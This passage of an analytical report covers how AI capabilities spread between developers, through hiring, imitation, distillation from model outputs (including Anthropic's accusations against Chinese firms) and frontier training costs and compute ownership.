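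The group of leading companies was also less stable than in other kinds of work. Li and colleagues ranked companies by a measure that gives more credit for hiring from highly ranked companies. In the United States, 72.6% of companies in the top tenth stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other jobs. A company that rose by one standard deviation on this measure was worth about 2.3% more the following year than expected from its workforce and assets.

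Li and colleagues suggest that new staff may bring valuable knowledge with them, but they did not measure this, and they acknowledge another explanation, which is that a company with good prospects attracts both researchers and investors. The sample also leaves out China and unlisted companies, so it misses every move to OpenAI or Anthropic. The study provides good evidence that a small and changing group of companies hires most of the people, but much weaker evidence about what those people teach their new colleagues.

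### Talk, and why distance still matters

Epoch AI also lists gossip between researchers as a way for ideas to spread. One conversation can reveal that a method works or that a promising idea is a dead end, although it rarely conveys a full recipe. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI companies learn this way. Economists have had to look for traces that contact between researchers leaves, such as citations and joint papers.

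The classic study is by Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson, who asked in 1993 whether inventors learn more from work done nearby. They took US patents from 1975 and 1980 and found the later patents that cited them. They matched each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the original. This accounted for the clustering of related industries, since a semiconductor patent from Silicon Valley will attract local citations if most semiconductor firms are there. For the 1980 patents, excluding companies' citations of their own patents, citing patents were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the original patent. The effect faded only slowly with time.

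The result depends heavily on the controls. In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the analysis with narrower technology classes, and the clustering within the United States largely disappeared, though inventors still cited patents from their own country more than expected. It is safer to conclude that national borders slow the spread of ideas, while the effect of being in the same city is uncertain. Citations are also an imperfect measure of learning, because patent examiners add many of them.

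*The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) studied joint AI research across 26 Chinese provinces and other regions of the same rank, using 176,441 papers from 2006 to 2020 to measure how often researchers in each pair of regions wrote papers together. The study tested whether a region filed more AI patents when its partner regions were filing more, allowing for its own research spending, income and other characteristics. Regions already strong in AI might choose each other as partners, so the study used a statistical correction based on where leading universities had been founded before 1966, long before the AI boom.

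They found a small positive effect. When a region's partners filed 10% more patents per person, the region itself filed about 0.5% more. The estimate is only just statistically significant.

The benefit varied widely between regions. It rose with the share of a region's high-tech research spending that came from private Chinese firms, but state-owned and foreign-owned firms showed no similar pattern. Barabuffi and colleagues argue that private firms face more competition and so have a stronger reason to turn outside science into products. This would be an example of absorptive capacity, and it could mean that research partnerships widen the gap between regions.

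The size of that difference is doubtful. Applied literally, the published formula gives a positive effect only where private firms account for more than about 52% of the spending. In a typical region in the data their share is about 27%, which would make the effect negative. Joint research seems unlikely to reduce a region's patents, so the direction of this finding is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The study also ends in 2020 and measures patents, which most language-model research never produces.

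These studies help explain how knowledge can be available worldwide and still spread unevenly. A paper reaches Lagos and San Francisco on the same day, but the reader in San Francisco is more likely to know someone who has tried the method, work for a company that can use it, and have chips to test it on.

### Learning that something works

An AI company can keep its methods secret but not the fact that its product works, as was true of the first makers of rayon. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners thought impossible until Roger Bannister ran it in 1954.

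A competitor's success can make a project worth funding even if it reveals nothing about the method. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it succeeded. At a 10% chance of success, the expected return is $5 million, so a sensible company declines. If a competitor then demonstrates that the thing can be done, and the company raises its estimate to 60%, the expected return rises to $30 million.

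In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet made public, by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest but did not publish the full method and code until July 2021. By then, a team led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had built its own system, RoseTTAFold, using what was public and some new ideas. Epoch AI says the academics came pretty close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

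Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. It withheld the design and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and reported that it performed comparably to o1 on reasoning tasks. Several other laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

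DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared, so it was already training models to reason with rewards, and OpenAI's announcement deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI's o1 added strong evidence that this approach was worth pursuing on a larger scale, along with a target to aim for. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had also trained R1 on answers from their models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications suggest the published recipe works well enough without such examples.

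Both cases are well-remembered successes, so they probably make copying look faster than it usually is. Meta took two years to produce its imperfect copy of GPT-3. The speed of copying seems to depend on what the followers lack. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, and the reasoning training on top of it was cheap. GPT-3's imitators mostly lacked compute and experienced staff.

### What the leaders learn from the followers

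Knowledge also flows towards the companies with the most compute. For example, DeepSeek published a full explanation of its multi-head latent attention in May 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could read the paper as easily as any start-up could. A Transformer stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens as it generates text, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. DeepSeek's method compresses this store by 93.3%.

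If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a laboratory with ten times as many chips as its competitor still has ten times the capacity after both adopt it. A published idea narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more, for instance because the larger one had already found it in secret. Epoch AI concludes that copying methods is unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. It points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy the leaders' finished methods. Even a follower that understood a new model's methods perfectly on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

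Secrecy makes the exchange of ideas uneven. The leading US companies can use everything published by DeepSeek and the universities, who have to piece together the leaders' methods from hints, new recruits and the behaviour of finished products. Secrecy also makes the exchange hard to measure, because a company that doesn't describe its training doesn't reveal whose ideas it used. GPT-6 Astra may well depend on methods first published in China, but readers can't check this from its system card.

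## How much can be copied from a model's answers?

A company that sells access to a model can keep its training methods secret, but its customers see the model's answers. Another developer can collect those answers and train a second model on them without learning how the company built the first. Developers call this distillation, and they call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

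### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for companies to make their own models cheaper to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to imitate the probabilities that large ones produce. A network that classifies pictures scores every possible label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a picture of a BMW, a good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These ratios reflect what the network has learned about which things look alike, which the top label alone leaves out.

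When the wrong labels all have probabilities near zero, the student learns little from the ratios between them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of label i and q_i its probability. Suppose the scores for "BMW", "garbage truck" and "carrot" are 10, 4 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities at the same high temperature come close to the teacher's.

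On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the network trained alone had no safeguards against memorising its examples. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, apparently because it had learned from the large network's probabilities which other digits looked a little like a 3.

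In a language model, the labels are tokens, and the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token. The original method requires these probabilities, and in its simplest versions both models must also divide text into tokens in the same way. *CoRD* (2026), a refinement of the method, still has both requirements. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models don't give customers the necessary information. The original method is therefore mainly useful to companies distilling their own models and to anyone with an open-weight teacher.

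### Training on written answers

With a closed teacher, a developer sees only the text of its answers. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, stores the answers and discards the bad ones, for instance by checking mathematical results against known solutions. It then fine-tunes the student, an existing model, by training it further to predict the teacher's answers token by token. Nearly everyone now calls this distillation too, although it doesn't fit the 2015 sense of the word and Lambert prefers to call it training on synthetic data.

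Each example contains less information when the student sees only the token that the teacher wrote and not the probabilities of the alternatives. Worked solutions make up for some of the loss. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on solutions from commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On school word problems, its score rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. On harder mathematics, it scored between 12% and 16% with worked solutions, not much better than the 11% it reached with final answers alone. The near-zero starting score on the word problems suggests that some of the gain came from learning how to set out an answer. Even so, the difference between the two tests is large, and it fits what happened when DeepSeek distilled R1.

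### Which abilities fade in smaller students

DeepSeek had collected about 800,000 examples for R1's own training. Roughly 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems, written by an intermediate version of R1 and filtered for correctness. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. DeepSeek then used the same examples to fine-tune several smaller open-weight models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, without any reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent:

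| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

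The largest student kept at least 87% of R1's score on every test. The smallest kept 86% on the easier mathematics test, but only 36% on competition mathematics and 26% on programming. Its science score overstates its ability, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing would get 25% right.

The students differ in more than size. DeepSeek started the two smallest from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which probably helped their mathematics scores more than their other scores. The smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored lower on science and programming, so anyone judging it by mathematics alone would have badly overrated it.

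Training on R1's answers also worked better than reinforcement learning for a model of this size. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 47.0% on AIME after DeepSeek trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

Distillation may mostly make a student more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested a variant that uses the teacher's probabilities to correct answers the student writes itself. In all 27 combinations of method, model size and test, the distilled student's success rate on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems the original student had solved at least once in many attempts. The range of problems it could solve at all barely changed. On the hardest mathematics, students with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer scored no more than a tenth as high as the teacher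 when they reasoned at length, partly because they often failed to mark a final answer. These results may not apply to a large model trained on written answers, because the students were small and the kind of distillation was different.

Narrow skills are much easier to copy. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five closed models jointly predicted which parts of a document readers would focus on, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned from their scores on 10,000 documents. The student kept 90% of their combined advantage and matched the best single model, at a cost of a few hundredths of a cent per document. Distillation may therefore give a company nearly everything it wants if it needs one task done cheaply, but it will not if the company wants a general rival to the teacher.

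### How much compute copying might save

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It started from the R1 results. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same score on the science test, and orders of magnitude less than ordinary models with the same score on MATH. Because the two tests disagree so much, neither is a good measure of the overall saving.

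Epoch AI's other evidence is indirect. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially tests of factual recall. The savings are also in training data for Olmo and in parameters for OpenAI's models, and nobody knows exactly how either translates into compute.

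DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning the R1 students on text samples from the teacher, whereas Epoch AI believed they had learned from the teacher's probabilities. The R1 results are therefore more relevant to copying a closed model than Epoch AI assumed. The tests still disagree, though, and "several-fold" is still an educated guess.

### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and reasoning over long tasks. Anthropic said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

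Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with these companies and, in the same post, uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence, but outsiders can't examine the technical data it used. Liu (2026) reported in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that CNN had asked all three companies for comment, but included no replies.

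In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using a further 28.8 million exchanges to distil its models. SCSP, a US policy group that favours stronger countermeasures, puts the total at 44.8 million or more in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but labels the figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Alibaba did not respond to China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime's industry institute, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". In September, China's commerce ministry called similar US government claims groundless and said that American companies distil models too, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

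Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they don't measure how much the companies gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it made with its own models for R1, and Lambert, in Interconnects, judged their effect negligible. He thought the other two companies could have collected enough to improve a model meaningfully. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is his assumption, they would have 150 to 400 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion for the equivalent stage of training. But he added that answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case.

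Distillation is also hard to prove for individual models. When US officials claimed in July that Moonshot had distilled an American model to build Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to find what Chinese organisations had written about themselves. In the review, published in November 2026 in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters concluded that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

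In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Neither the university nor Alibaba responded to Reuters.

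This is better evidence than Anthropic's that the practice exists, because the developers described it themselves. But it is weak evidence of how much the practice matters, since documents can't show what share of a model's ability came from the teacher, and companies are unlikely to publish anything that would embarrass them. Reuters' sources disagreed about its importance. A US official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

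### What the student's developer still has to supply

Fine-tuning takes little compute because the student model is already pretrained. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total, and it went through them two or three times. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, that training comes to roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about two months. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on that many, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 1,700 times as much as the distillation and nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for R1 itself.

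A developer that wants a frontier model also has to do its own reinforcement learning. The model has to learn from its own attempts at problems, so the developer can't buy those attempts from another company. Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the compute. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that a teacher's answers are most useful at the start, when a model enters an unfamiliar field, and that they contribute a shrinking share of the final performance as companies do more reinforcement learning. A few thousand good examples can be enough for the model to start solving some of the new problems, after which it can learn by practice.

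*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that Chinese laboratories would lose little if American companies cut off their access. They could pay Chinese experts to write solutions, as American companies pay experts at home, or let a model produce many attempts and train it on the correct ones. R1-Zero had already learned to reason without worked examples. Zyphra itself distils other companies' models because this is much cheaper than hiring experts, so the author has relevant experience but also a reason to defend the practice. The argument is convincing that Chinese progress would continue, but less convincing that it would continue at the same speed, since both alternatives require more money or compute.

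Someone also has to pay to train the teacher model. DeepSeek put the cost of creating R1's fine-tuning examples at about $10,000, compared with a little under $6 million for the disclosed training of R1 and its base model. A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once did better than the larger Opus because Anthropic had distilled it so well from Opus. But a company that depends on another company's teacher has to wait until the owner has trained it and sells access, and the owner can keep its strongest model to itself.

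### A spillover through the product

Distillation gives the student's developer some of the teacher's abilities but not the methods behind them. The developer may well pay for the answers, but the price of a few million answers is a tiny part of what the teacher cost to develop, and the difference is a knowledge spillover. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic calls this a "massive subsidy" to competitors and compares it with hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. That comparison exaggerates the transfer, because answers don't include the chips, the unpublished methods or a finished frontier model.

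Producing an answer takes chip time, which is rival, but only once. The stored answer is non-rival, so a developer can train any number of student models on it. The teacher model's owner can make its answers partly excludable by refusing customers and forbidding copying in its terms, but only until the answers circulate. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models on the ordinary web pages it had collected to train its base model, and says it had not set out to include them.

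American companies benefit from the same kind of spillover. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American lab Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Kimi's weights are open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. If Moonshot learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of what Anthropic paid for may have reached an American competitor through China.

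## What does frontier training cost, and who holds the compute?

Published cost figures for leading AI models differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but they cover different things. DeepSeek reported about $5.6 million for one training run of V3, the base model for R1. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That total covers everything Anthropic used its chips for, including answering customers' questions.

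### Four costs that people confuse

The final training run is the job that produces the released model. Research compute also includes experiments, abandoned runs and the generation of training data. The purchase price of a cluster covers the chips, servers and network bought before training starts, and the same cluster can train several models. A company's total spending also includes staff, marketing and the chip time for serving customers.

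DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million training cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Much of the public took the figure for the full cost, although, as heise online's *DeepSeek* points out, the company had warned that it left out earlier research and experiments.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that the pretraining experiments used two to four times as much compute as the reported run, and that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million. It also estimates that the company's chips probably cost over $1 billion, assuming $30,000 for an H100. That seems too high, because the article quotes estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s. The A100 is an older chip with about a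 third of the H100's speed, so the equivalent number of H100s would cost at most $500 million.

OpenAI's costs in 2024 show the same pattern on a larger scale. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs for its released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion it spent on research compute. OpenAI rented its chips, in data centres with 0.6 gigawatts of power at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A one-gigawatt AI data centre now costs $38 billion to build and equip, so 0.6 gigawatts would cost about $23 billion. OpenAI spent about $12.5 billion in total in 2024, based on the revenue and operating loss that Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

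| | DeepSeek, around V3 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training | $5.6 million (one run) | $500 million (all released models) |
| Research compute | A further $11–22 million for pretraining experiments alone | $5 billion |
| Buying the hardware | $61 million for V3's 2,048 chips, at $30,000 each | $23 billion, including buildings |
| Total spending in a year | $500 million | $12.5 billion |

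Most of these figures are rough estimates, but the gaps between rows are far larger than the likely errors. DeepSeek's total spending was about 90 times its headline figure.

Even a well-documented project has the same problem. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of its largest model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour, but that mostly covers applying a recipe the team had already worked out. Choosing one setting for one stage of post-training took four runs, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, or about $74,000 at the same price. The paper therefore reports how long each stage took, which the team considers more representative than a single dollar figure.

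### Turning FLOP into dollars

Outsiders usually estimate the cost of a final run from its training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the top of Barnett's range for frontier models in 2025, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 347 million chip-hours

347 million × $2 ≈ $694 million

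With 100,000 chips, the run would last about 145 days.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip speed and hourly price. An H100 can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision commonly used for training, so the example assumes that it achieves about 40% of its maximum. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on H800s, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Under those assumptions, the same run would cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion. The hourly price of renting a chip also rose by around 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

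Each FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends much of its time writing answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. In their main text, Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of the chips' maximum speed, and in their appendix they assume 1% to 10%.

Buying the hardware costs much more than one training run. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. The other server components and the network roughly double that, based on the ratios in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). So for a $694 million run, a developer must either buy about $6 billion of hardware or find a cloud company willing to rent it out.

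Cottier and colleagues found an even wider gap for GPT-4, estimating that the hardware cost $800 million to buy and the final training run cost $40 million. This amortised cost covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average, but the researchers consider them too high for developers that own their chips or negotiate private rates.

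The choice of method can change a cost estimate by a factor of ten. Cottier's earlier study estimated that all the compute for GPT-3, including trial and error, cost $49 million. The 2024 paper, with Cottier as lead author, estimated $4 million, using depreciation and a smaller allowance for experiments.

### How fast the cost is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers use more chips at once, train for longer and buy better chips. Since 2023, the performance that a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year. Dividing one trend by the other gives the growth in cost:

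5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

Epoch AI's own figure for growth in training cost is 3.5 times a year, which is close enough given that the two trends cover different periods. If both trends continued, a successor trained two years after the $694 million run would use 25 times the compute and cost about $8.5 billion.

Chip performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Growth in training compute has become harder to check, and Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

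In an older estimate that still circulates, Cottier and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the amortised cost of frontier training had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their sample was 41 models that each ranked in the top ten for training compute at release. They projected that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth by a factor of 3.5 a year from the same starting point, GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, would give about $4.7 billion by then.

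The same paper divided the full cost of developing four models (GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra) into hardware, staff and energy. Hardware accounted for 47% to 64% and research staff for 29% to 49%. The staff figure includes equity as well as salaries; without equity, it falls to about a third or less. Energy accounted for only 2% to 6%, although a company may still struggle to get enough electricity.

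Staff probably account for a smaller share today. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, but OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs. In more recent accounts compiled by Epoch AI, staff made up 15% of total expenses at MiniMax and 23% at Zhipu (Z.ai). But these totals include the cost of serving customers and other expenses that the 2024 study left out, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

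### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026, while preparing to go public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that $2.38 billion of this went on serving paying customers, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs all this work on shared chips and doesn't disclose how much it spent on training alone.

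Anthropic spent $14.4 billion more on compute in the first nine months than it had a year earlier, a rise of 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies about $18.8 billion in total, including $9.8 billion in the third quarter, which agrees with Epoch AI's "nearly $10 billion". In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, so its total costs were about $17.5 billion, more than half of which was compute.

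Anthropic has also committed to spending $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute. Only about $70 billion is due within a year, and the company has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded those bookings, so it had to buy another $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices. Some of the larger deals are flexible. For example, from early 2027 Anthropic can end an agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice.

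OpenAI spends more, although its figures are less detailed. Jacobs's figures imply that its operating expenses were about $34 billion in 2025. Research and development accounted for $19.18 billion of that, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Its costs for the quarter were therefore about $21 billion, though these figures are adjusted and may leave out some expenses.

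### Who owns the chips

Most of this money goes to a few very large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

The estimate measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. It compares chips by their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so it ignores differences in memory and networking that affect the speed of real training runs. It also leaves out some owners, and if these are mostly small companies, the five companies' true share is lower than 71%, though probably still a large majority.

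OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use, often from companies that also compete with them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, resell Claude and offer rival products, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. SpaceXAI, which develops its own frontier models, has agreed to rent Anthropic all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another, Colossus 2 in Memphis. Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre, with an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed in the worked example, it could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about ten days.

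### Who uses them

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
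| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. OpenAI's figure is better supported because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Google's and Meta's ranges are wide because the companies don't disclose how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of the business.

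The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used about 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and they used about half. Epoch AI judges that the five probably used less than half.

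Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and to smaller developers, open-weight models and models for images, biology or robotics. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, although that half includes some business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. By outside estimates, recommendation systems used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025.

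The leaders' share of the world's AI compute is likely to rise. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% share and kept growing a third faster than the world each year, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds new capacity.

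### How much the largest companies are investing

In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the largest data-centre companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, the plans Fortune reported for Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta alone totalled as much as $740 billion. Axios notes that some of the money goes to maintaining existing systems and to leases and power contracts for future data centres, rather than to chips for immediate use.

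Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the companies' actual spending also rose, from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and projected more than $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

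### Which countries the compute belongs to

The five largest owners and the five developers in the table are all American. China is the only other country with a substantial share of frontier training. Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

That comparison assigns each model's training compute to the countries associated with the model. It doesn't show where the chips are or who owns them. An American company, for example, can train a model in a data centre abroad. The comparison also depends on estimates for models whose developers disclose nothing. The exact division between the United States and China is therefore uncertain, but a third country is unlikely to have a comparable amount of frontier training.

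## How much of the leaders' advantage comes from compute, and how much from ideas?

A company can build a better model than its competitors by using more training compute, better methods, or both. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the leading companies no longer disclose much about either. Some researchers have tried to find out by analyzing statistics on hundreds of models. Others have rebuilt old designs to measure how much each improvement helped.

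### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the researchers adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They fitted this formula:

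ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

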